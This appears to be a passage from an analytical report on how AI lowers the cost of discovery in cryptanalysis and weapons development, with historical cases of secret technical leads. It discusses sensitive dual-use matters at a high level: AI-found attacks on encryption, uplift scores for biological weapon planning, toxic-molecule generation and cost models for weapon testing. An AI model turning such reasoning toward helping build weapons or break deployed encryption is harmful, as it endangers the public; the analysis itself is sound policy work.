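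Anthropic acknowledged that its algorithm is much slower than existing attacks at real key sizes. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 independent cryptographers, agreed and called the computation required "galactic". Even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, wouldn't be enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers.

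The group nevertheless took the result seriously. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* gives the fullest account of its assessment. If engineers enlarged the standards in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group expects others to improve the attack soon, and says the key question is whether improvements could ever make it efficient enough to break the real standards. The group recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography and asked NIST to standardise schemes based on other kinds of mathematics.

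Anthropic said the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. A thorough search that fails to break a scheme can also be valuable, because it gives people better reason to trust the scheme.

The AI search explored structured lattices, which experts had worried about for years. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) pointed out in June that a well-known 2009 encryption system is vulnerable to a fast quantum attack when it uses the same kind of structure as ML-KEM. Still, one of the independent researchers who reviewed the work told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the result was a surprise "as a theoretical matter".

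Neither The Block nor Root.cz reports what the search cost, so the lattice result can't be added to the comparison with experts.

### Cheaper attacks on RSA, and an old suspicion

AI can also reduce the resources needed to carry out a known attack. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a quantum computer could find them with Shor's algorithm, but the machine would have to be very large and run for a long time. Engineers estimate the work partly by counting Toffoli gates, a basic operation that takes a lot of a quantum computer's resources.

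Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a search guided by a language model to redesign the quantum calculation for factoring a 2048-bit RSA key, a common size. The new design needs just under a billion Toffoli gates, up to 78.6% fewer than the leading 2025 design, which needed at least 4.5 billion. It uses more qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) than the 2025 version with the fewest qubits, but the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates still fell by 70%.

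Nobody has a machine that can run the design, so Li and colleagues used simulations to check all but one part of the calculation. To save qubits, the design stores certain numbers in less space than they might need, and about once in ten billion cases a number doesn't fit. Random tests would almost never catch such a rare error, so they proved a limit on how often it can happen.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from AI. The largest saving came from looking up a value once per batch of primes instead of once per prime. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) independently used the same trick and reduced the number of gates by 15% to 46% without adding qubits. The attack also remains far off. The 2025 design needed just under a million physical qubits, while Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* says today's largest machines have a few thousand. Using fewer gates mainly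 shortens the calculation, which doesn't help anyone without a large enough machine.

Anthropic also used an AI model to settle an old suspicion about elliptic curves, mathematical objects that many public-key systems use. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency (NSA) generated starting values, or seeds, for several of these curves, and for more than 25 years some people suspected that it had chosen them to give itself a secret way in. TechRadar's *Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn't discovered* relays a report that an internal Claude model traced the origins of five seeds in under 30 minutes and found no weakness. The finding matters little in practice, since most researchers already trusted the curves, but it suggests that some questions in cryptography have stayed open because nobody tried hard enough to answer them.

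### Known tools and scarce checkers

Green made a similar point in Cryptography Engineering about the attack on HAWK. He thinks the attack applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, without any fundamentally new mathematics, and that AI is good at exactly this kind of work.

That is less of a limitation than it sounds, because the human break of SIKE also relied on an old theorem. If existing tools could expose flaws in many schemes, an AI system that can keep trying all of them can do a lot of damage without any deep new insight. Green expects more progress against public-key schemes than against symmetric ciphers. Public-key schemes depend on a few neat mathematical structures, while designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers messy. The lattice result in November fits his prediction. The LEA attack counts slightly against it, although nearly half of that cipher's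 rounds remain unbroken.

Green thinks checking results is the bigger obstacle. He finds that models are much better at producing results that look right than results that are right. Anthropic's experience supports him. Its researchers said they had spent most of their time over several months verifying the model's claims and were reaching the limits of their own knowledge.

Proof-checking software could relieve this shortage. Anthropic released its main lattice claims in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the theorem describes the real scheme, which often takes an expert. The method can work quickly when the question is clear. In late July, a researcher named Simon claimed to have found a quantum attack that would have undermined lattice cryptography. About two weeks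 later, three other researchers refuted the claim with a machine-checked proof, according to Keyfactor.

Nobody can use the attack in the lattice papers, but the review group expects early improvements, so caution is better supported than dismissal. Justin Drake, a researcher who works on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called the attack impractical but warned that later work has often made such attacks much more efficient. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a company that provides infrastructure for the cryptocurrency Solana, was among those who dismissed the papers, calling them a "nothingburger" in posts that The Block quotes. Rumours had frightened people before the papers came out, but Mumtaz had used the same word before he could read them, and his business has an obvious interest in calm.

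Anthropic has the opposite interest, since impressive discoveries advertise its models and it chooses which ones to publish. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code, but the $100,000 figure and the impression that such projects usually succeed depend on the company's word. Free Press Journal suggests that AI companies will need to share what they tried, which schemes they failed to break and how much effort each attempt took. Outsiders could then work out what an average success costs.

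## Weapons development: when ideas must be tested in the physical world

Running a program can confirm the HAWK attack, but someone has to make and test a new poison, explosive or aircraft to find out whether it works. That takes materials, skilled people and time. How much AI saves in weapons development therefore depends on how well computer predictions match results in the laboratory or on the test range.

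Because states publish little about their weapons research, much of the best evidence comes from medicine and biology, where researchers must also turn promising predictions into working products and usually report the results.

### A list of 40,000 molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes the best-known demonstration, in which a small American drug company took a model built to find medicines and used it to search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons and many were new, but the researchers made none of them.

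The experiment showed that by 2022 generating candidates took almost no effort. Nobody tested the predicted scores, so it didn't show how many of the 40,000 would really be toxic. For a weapon to be usable, someone must also be able to make it in quantity, store it and deliver it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a usable weapon has to meet five requirements, a candidate has an even chance of meeting each one, and each test costs $10,000. One candidate in 32 meets all five. To find one, the developer runs an average of 32 first tests, 16 second tests, then 8, 4 and 2, for a total of 62 tests costing $620,000. A model that proposes 400,000 molecules instead of 40,000 doesn't reduce that cost. A model that predicted toxicity perfectly would let the developer skip the first test, but the other four would still cost about $300,000.

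A shortage of candidates was probably never the main obstacle. States have known how to make chemical weapons for over a century, and a group able to make and use a new one could generally use an existing one.

### Where AI saves money in drug development

Drug companies have followed AI-designed molecules much further. *Digital Alchemy*, a review of AI in drug discovery, describes how Insilico Medicine designed six molecules against a disease-related protein in 21 days. Four worked well in biochemical tests, two worked in living cells, and the leading candidates also behaved well in mice. Two out of six is an excellent result, but laboratory tests were needed to identify those two.

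When AI speeds up drug discovery, the whole project speeds up by a smaller factor. *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine* credits AI with cutting the discovery stage of another Insilico drug from six years to 18 months. It also says that an approved drug usually takes more than ten years and costs about $2.6 billion. If the six years were part of a ten-year project, making discovery four times as fast would cut the project to five and a half years, which is less than twice as fast.

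That drug has not yet completed development. It entered Phase II trials in 2024, according to *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery*. In Phase II, researchers first look closely at whether a drug works in patients, and more candidates fail at this stage than at any other.

Clinical trials exist largely to show that a drug is safe, so a weapons developer can skip much of this testing. Testing therefore probably makes up a smaller share of the cost of a chemical weapon than of a drug. Drug development is also a poor guide to the cost of producing a weapon in secret, with materials that governments control.

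Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) gives prices for one step of the process, designing proteins that attach tightly to a chosen molecule. The company had let its model spend up to $10,000 per target on computing for this step. It then had a model rewrite more than 30 publicly available programs for such work, which took under four weeks and made them about four times faster on average. If the price of the computing falls in proportion, the $10,000 limit would fall to $2,500.

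Laboratories still have to test whether designs attach to their targets. If a team tests 50 designs at an assumed $100 each, testing adds $5,000, so the total falls from $15,000 to $7,500, a saving of half instead of three quarters. Anthropic's announcement came with a design competition that includes laboratory tests of more than 5,000 proteins.

AI can also design genomes that work in living organisms. Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, announced that 16 AI-designed genomes had produced viruses that could infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The researchers' 2025 preprint described about 300 designs, so roughly one in 19 worked.

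They could work with that hit rate because laboratories can test such viruses on bacteria quickly, cheaply and safely. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out that the viruses infect bacteria and not humans. Nobody has a comparably cheap and safe way to test hundreds of designs for their effect on people.

### Beginners in the laboratory

Making and testing a candidate takes practical skill, and AI might supply some of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this idea. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety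 filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

The tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, and used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI completed all three, compared with five without it.

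| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks: rate assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks: rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks: result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells: result among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

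The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, and it clearly did not. But so few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a useful effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an explanation by the organisation that ran the trial, says that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

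The AI group did better on smaller measures of progress. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

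Even a modest gain could add up over a long project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, success on all three would become 2.7 times as likely. The data don't support an effect that large, though. The same statistical model estimated that AI made success on the whole core sequence about 1.3 times as likely, again with a wide range.

The evidence is mixed on whether tacit knowledge explains the weak result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands. But more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

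The models also failed at work that needed no manual skill. To assemble DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments and materials, and the models frequently suggested wrong ones. Participants with AI submitted their first orders sooner, but those orders were no more likely to be correct. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. This suggests that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier.

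This affects how long the result will remain a good guide. Better models can correct bad advice within months, but people will still need practice to handle cells well. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the greatest harm the best models could cause. However, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real group would.

### Good answers and working experiments

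AI helped beginners far more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks. The 4.16 measures accuracy on computer tasks and the 1.4 measures success in a laboratory, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if AI mainly improved the parts of a project that people can do at a desk.

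Developers' own tests have often measured only that part. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that people who used the model to write plans for obtaining a biological weapon scored 63%, against 25% for people with only the internet. But participants in the laboratory trial who could use Opus 4 completed no more of the core sequence than the others. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3, another model in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on problem-solving questions in their own specialities.

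A beginner may not notice when a good-sounding answer is wrong, or know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why trained researchers have had more success with AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that experts in neighbouring fields may also use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

The same help could matter more to a trained scientist than to a beginner. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed. A beginner has a 50% chance at each step, and AI raises that to 60%. A trained scientist has a 95% chance at nine of the steps but only 10% at the tenth, which is outside their field, and AI raises the tenth to 60%.

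| | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Trained scientist | 6.3% | 37.8% |

Suppose AI makes a beginner and a scientist each about six times as likely to succeed. The beginner will still almost certainly fail, while the scientist will now succeed more than a third of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why researchers can't use a trial with beginners to determine how much AI would help a state laboratory or a group that has recruited one or two specialists.

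There is little direct evidence about trained scientists who use AI for weapons development. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. If the company is right about what they were doing, some trained people already consider AI worth using for this work. The statement doesn't establish that AI brought them any closer to a weapon.

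Fears of an AI system developing a weapon entirely by itself go well beyond the public evidence. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, which takes the danger seriously, says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own initiative or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent.

### A 21-hour search and a four-year study

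A search run by Anthropic's biology laboratory is a harmless test of how far a large parallel search can get when the answer lies in nature. The company asked its model to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use these enzymes widely, and an unusual one might lead to a new tool. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a survey of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins.

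About 950 copies of the model worked on it for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed those to 20, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. One copy found a long series of regular repeats in the DNA next to one of the enzymes. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

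Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that an expert would need weeks or months to do the same sifting. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for a specialist, one to three months would cost about $17,000 to $50,000. The AI search used about 210 million tokens, which would cost between $200 and $20,000 at the rates implied by the simulated network attack and the AES work described earlier. The range is wide because the price depends heavily on how much of the text the model reads and how much it writes, so the saving in money is much less clear than the saving in time.

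The search found an interesting enzyme system, but Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says that nobody yet knows its function. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and their first experiments suggest that the virus carrying the repeats copies them into a set of short RNAs. The preprint had not yet been peer-reviewed when Anthropic announced the finding. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating.

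CRISPR shows how long the work after an initial observation can take. Researchers first described its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no one showed that it could be programmed to cut chosen DNA until 2012. Faster searching would not have shortened those 25 years, because scientists had noticed the repeats at the start.

How much of the discovery belongs to the AI is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen scientist said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's own work. The team had studied the system for four years.

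Yoon and colleagues have evidence on the other side. Their records of the search show the model examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats as unusual. They also traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the model could spot the pattern on its own, but it doesn't settle whether something the model had learned earlier made it more likely to look there. Outsiders can't check that without knowing what it was trained on.

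The dispute affects how to estimate the cost of discovery. If the model had no help from the Copenhagen work, a 21-hour search found something that very few people knew about. If it did have help, the cost of the search leaves out years of other people's research. In either case, comparing 21 hours with four years would be misleading, because the Copenhagen team spent that time studying the system as well as finding it.

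### Simulation in the weapons laboratories

Nuclear weapon designers have more experience than most engineers at working without full tests. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Its laboratories rely on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and on simulations, which they check against data from more than a thousand earlier tests.

Livermore, one of these laboratories, has published a measure of what AI adds. Its National Ignition Facility fires lasers at a tiny capsule of fuel to make the atoms fuse, partly to study the physics of thermonuclear weapons. Simulations had led its designers to hope for ignition, a self-sustaining burn, by 2012, but they didn't achieve it until December 2022. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears et al., 2025) describes an AI model that predicted, before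 the successful experiment, a 74% chance of ignition.

One correct forecast doesn't prove that the model is reliable. But it combined simulations with the results of a decade of disappointing tests at the same facility, and that data, which the early simulations lacked, made a good prediction possible.

If that holds for weapons in general, it favours established powers. China has carried out 45 nuclear tests, less than a twentieth as many as the United States. A country starting its first programme has no test data of its own, so it could use the same AI model as the United States and still make much worse predictions.

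Governments still expect large gains. In 2025 Los Alamos installed OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers for use by all three American nuclear weapons laboratories. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories through AI. The department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. Neither announcement included measured savings in weapons development.

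Chinese claims are no easier to check. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said human planners would have needed 48 hours, which would make the model 3,600 times faster. But the task was planning rather than weapons design, and the speed is not evidence that the assessments were right.

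Air combat better illustrates the gap between simulation and real flight. In August 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none in a simulated contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's teams first flew AI in a real dogfight against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. In the ten months to that September, they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software that the aircraft needed to fly safely. The AI could learn the basics in a simulator, where crashes cost almost nothing, but the engineers needed real flights to find out what the simulator had missed.

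### Cheap tests and expensive tests

How much a developer gains depends on the price of those real tests. Take a small drone that costs $1,000 to build and fly, and a missile that costs $5 million. Suppose each design costs $10,000 to produce and one in 20 works. The search-cost formula then gives the following totals, with all the inputs invented:

| What changes | Small drone | Missile |
|---|---|---|
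| Starting point | $220,000 | $100.2 million |
| Designs 100 times cheaper to produce | $22,000 | $100.0 million |
| Designs four times as likely to work | $55,000 | $25.1 million |

Cheap designs cut the drone's cost by 90% but barely affect the missile's. The missile developer needs designs that are more likely to work, which requires a model that predicts test results well. States with long records of missile tests are best placed to train one.

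A small state or an armed group has a much better chance of developing the drone. It can build a cheap design, crash it and try another the next day, and an open-weight model may be good enough to suggest the changes. This part of weapons development looks the most like software development, and ideas that AI makes easier to produce seem most likely to spread here.

### Laboratories that run themselves

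AI could also make the tests themselves cheaper by running them with robots. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* had already described a "robot scientist" called Eve in 2015. Eve tested some compounds, used the results to predict which others were promising, and tested those next. It found that an anti-cancer compound strongly blocks an enzyme of a malaria parasite. Its makers concluded from an economic model that choosing compounds this way costs less than testing them all.

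Newer systems do more of the planning. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, systems built on language models have planned and carried out physical experiments on their own. But a system can run an experiment correctly and still misinterpret the result.

Even when robots speed up physical experiments, experts may still have to establish what the robots have made, as happened in materials research. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the same data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Many of the samples were probably known compounds that the automated analysis had misidentified.

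If robots become reliable, the length of each experiment will limit how fast research can go. Suppose an experiment runs for two days and a team then needs a week to study the result and plan the next one. That allows about 40 rounds a year. An AI system that did this analysis and planning instantly would allow about 180, or four and a half times as many. A better AI system couldn't shorten the two days, though it might need fewer rounds. A laboratory could also buy more robots and run independent experiments at the same time.

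Some tests are slow because of what they measure. An army that wants to store a missile for 20 years has to know how the fuel will age. Engineers can heat samples to speed up the ageing, but they then depend on a model of how heated fuel compares with fuel stored for 20 years.

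## Historical cases: how long secret technical leads lasted and what they were worth

Using AI to discover something first gains little if rivals discover it a few months later. Nobody has long experience of leads won with AI, but governments have held secret leads in codebreaking and nuclear weapons, and enough records are now public to measure how long those leads lasted and what they were worth. Most lasted between three and sixteen years, and the longest were not the most valuable.

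### The Bombe

In the Second World War, German forces encrypted radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose turning wheels changed the substitution after every letter. An operator typically chose and ordered three of five wheels and set each to one of 26 positions, which gave about a million combinations. A plugboard that swapped ten pairs of letters multiplied that number by 150 trillion.

Polish mathematicians began reading Enigma traffic in 1932 and passed their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. Alan Turing then designed a new machine, the Bombe, at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. The first one went into use in 1940.

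A Bombe needed a crib, a guess at some of the words in the message, such as the standard opening of a weather report. At each wheel position, the machine tested possible plugboard pairings for one letter in the crib. A pairing was wrong if it implied that the plugboard connected one letter to two others at once. If every pairing failed, the machine ruled out that wheel position without searching the 150 trillion plugboard settings. It stopped at the few remaining positions, and people checked those by hand.

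A Bombe took about 20 minutes to run through one choice and order of wheels. There were 60 possible choices and orders, so one machine could run through them all in 20 hours, or 60 machines could do it in 20 minutes. Even a clerk who could test one position a minute would have needed two years without a break.

The Bombe greatly reduced *v*, the cost of checking an idea in the search-cost formula, but did not change *g*, the cost of producing one. A wrong crib wasted the whole run, and good cribs came from captured papers and from people who knew the habits of German operators. Bletchley made little regular progress against the German navy's Enigma until the Royal Navy seized settings and codebooks from German vessels in 1941. When the Atlantic U-boats added a fourth wheel to their machines in February 1942, Bletchley could not read most of their messages for about ten months, until it received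 codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking submarine.

By the end of the war Britain had about 200 Bombes, and Bletchley employed roughly 9,000 people to run them and to sort, translate and interpret the messages. The lead lasted five years, and Germany never discovered it. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, thought the lead shortened the war by at least two years. Other historians consider that estimate too high, but few doubt that the lead was very valuable.

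### Sixteen years of differential cryptanalysis

The longest lead in these cases was in differential cryptanalysis, a general technique for attacking ciphers. In 1977 the US government adopted an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) revealed that he and the other designers had known about the technique by 1974.

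The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes its secret key into a message with an operation written ⊕, which compares two binary digits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. If the same key digits *k* go into both messages, *a* and *b*, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

and the key disappears from the difference between them. The messages then pass through lookup tables called S-boxes. For a given difference going in, some differences come out more often than others, so the attacker can follow the likeliest chain of differences through the cipher's 16 rounds. When a pair comes out with the predicted difference, the attacker can start to deduce digits of the key.

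IBM's designers chose the S-boxes to make such chains unlikely. No S-box could turn a given input difference into any particular output difference more than a quarter of the time. Other rules forced a chain through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. If the steps are independent, the chance that a chain holds over the 12 rounds that matter most to an attacker is therefore at most about (1/4)^19.2, or one in 360 billion.

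*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) made the technique public and described an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Biham and Shamir's later attack on all 16 rounds needed about 160 trillion chosen messages. That is fewer than the 72 quadrillion possible keys, but the target has to encrypt every message, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

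IBM had kept quiet after talks with the NSA. According to Coppersmith, publishing the design rules would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and so weakened the American advantage over other countries. He was defending his own work, but outsiders had already reconstructed several of the rules from the published S-boxes.

The only publicly known use of the technique was defensive, to strengthen DES. Whether the NSA also used it to read foreign messages is unknown. The NSA may well have had targets, because designers who didn't know about the attack couldn't guard against it. The Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL. Academics broke a four-round version in 1988 with some of the same ideas, and an eight-round version in 1990 with the full method.

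### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

James Ellis worked for the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that protects government communications. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to distribute huge numbers of secret keys. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone was sure two people couldn't communicate securely without first sharing a secret, so nobody had a reason to look for a way.

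Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime telephone company report on a scheme in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line and then subtracted it. An eavesdropper couldn't subtract the noise. In a January 1970 paper, Ellis proved that something similar was possible for written messages, but his method needed impossibly large tables.

In 1973, six weeks after joining GCHQ, Clifford Cocks found a practical method overnight that was essentially RSA. His colleague Malcolm Williamson soon added a second method. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had already tried. Anthropic's model similarly had to be unaware of earlier attempts, or at least encouraged by a researcher, before it would look for new ideas against AES.

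Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in June 1976, over six years after Ellis. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA in April 1977, less than three and a half years after Cocks. None of them knew about the British work.

GCHQ shared the discovery with its allies but didn't use it. It had wanted a cheaper way to send keys to the armed forces, but computers were so slow that the method would have needed special hardware. Cocks thinks the agency made the right decision at the time. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agencies never understood the significance of what they had. Both can be true, since most of the method's eventual value came from internet commerce, which wasn't what GCHQ wanted it for. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis kept the secret but told him "you did more with it than we did", according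 to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

GCHQ also misjudged how soon it would lose the lead. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA history by Bomgardner, describes a classified paper from July 1976 in which Ellis wrote that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. The two had a working method a month later.

### RSA-129: better algorithms and more computers

No government is known to have held a lead in factoring large numbers, but the history of factoring shows how much a better idea can reduce the computation an attack needs. In 1977 RSA's inventors published an encrypted message that anyone could read by factoring a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and offered a $100 prize. Rivest estimated that factoring even a slightly smaller number would take at least 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored RSA-129 in April 1994.

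Atkins, Graff and colleagues, who organised the effort, separate the two reasons for this in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. Rivest had assumed an imaginary computer that could do a billion of the required multiplications a second. With a factoring method available by 1994, that computer would have needed about two months. Better algorithms alone had made the task 240 quadrillion times faster, or 24 quadrillion times if, as Atkins and colleagues suspect, Rivest lost track of a zero.

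A good workstation in 1994 was about 90,000 times slower than the imaginary computer and would have needed over 15,000 years with that method. The volunteers therefore used a faster algorithm, the quadratic sieve, which would have taken the workstation about 120 years, a further speedup of about 125 times. Altogether, better algorithms had cut the work on a given machine by a factor of roughly 3 × 10^19, or 3 × 10^18 if Rivest did lose a zero.

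The rest of the gain came from computing. By the rough measure that Atkins and colleagues use, a 1977 minicomputer would have needed about 5,000 years to run the quadratic sieve. Some 600 people lent spare time on more than 1,600 machines and finished the main stage in less than 220 days. Using faster machines, and many more of them, therefore made the work about 8,000 times faster. That gain is tiny compared with the gain from algorithms, but factoring the number would have been impractical without it.

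The forecast was also poor when Rivest made it. RSA's inventors soon published a better estimate, based on a newer algorithm, which put the number of operations needed to factor a number *n* at roughly

exp(√(ln *n* × ln ln *n*))

For RSA-129 this comes to about 6 × 10^17, or 19 years on the imaginary computer. The estimate had fallen from 40 quadrillion years to 19 by 1978, without any faster machine, because the original figure assumed the wrong algorithm. The new formula ignored part of the calculation, so 19 years was too low, but it was much closer to the truth than the first estimate.

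Factoring kept getting faster and cheaper. In 1996 a newer algorithm, the number field sieve, factored a 130-digit number in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken, according to Pomerance, who invented the quadratic sieve. By 2015 anyone could factor RSA-129 in about a day with around $30 of rented computing.

### The $250,000 machine that broke DES

Cheaper hardware finally allowed people to break DES by brute force. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try all 2^56 keys in a day, but the government disputed the estimate.

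In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine to search for DES keys and prove that officials were overstating the cipher's strength. EFF says the machine took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. It tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. This was slightly lucky, since it had tried only about a quarter of the keys and a full search would have taken nine and a half days. A network of tens of thousands of computers had set the previous record of 39 days.

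The machine cost one-eightieth as much as the one estimated in 1977, but was about nine times slower. According to Rambus, most of the budget went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost less. EFF published the complete design in a book.

Diffie pointed out that nobody could hide a huge collaboration over the internet, so it was useless against real secrets, whereas a machine in a private room could work unnoticed. EFF called its machine the first *unclassified* one. An intelligence agency with $20 million could presumably have built one much earlier, but no public record shows that any did, so outsiders cannot say how long any such lead lasted.

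Cipher designers can plan for cheaper hardware by using longer keys. Finding a 128-bit key by brute force takes 2^72 times as long as finding a 56-bit one, and no foreseeable fall in chip prices will offset that. Designers can't plan in the same way for an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

### The four-year nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The Soviet Union had obtained a description of the American bomb through espionage, mostly from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without espionage Soviet scientists could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. By that estimate, spying shortened the American lead from six or seven years to four.

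American intelligence, like GCHQ, expected its lead to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan within weeks of the first test. After that it gained less from its monopoly than one might expect. The monopoly may have made Soviet leaders more cautious, but it didn't stop them from taking control of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States had only about 50 bombs at that point.

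### Three young physicists and a library

By the 1960s American officials wanted to know how hard it would be for another country to design a nuclear bomb without secret information. The Livermore weapons laboratory tested this from 1964 to 1967 in the Nth Country Experiment, whose surviving records the National Security Archive (2025) has published. The laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from open sources. Robert Selden joined a year later, and Pipkorn left before the end. None of them had designed a weapon before, and they spent about three person-years on the project.

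They could have finished much sooner with the simple type of bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but they chose a plutonium design because it was harder and more interesting. Livermore's managers let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members couldn't give them hints through facial expressions. At the end, an experienced designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as the Hiroshima explosion. It was small enough to carry in an aircraft or a truck but too big for a missile.

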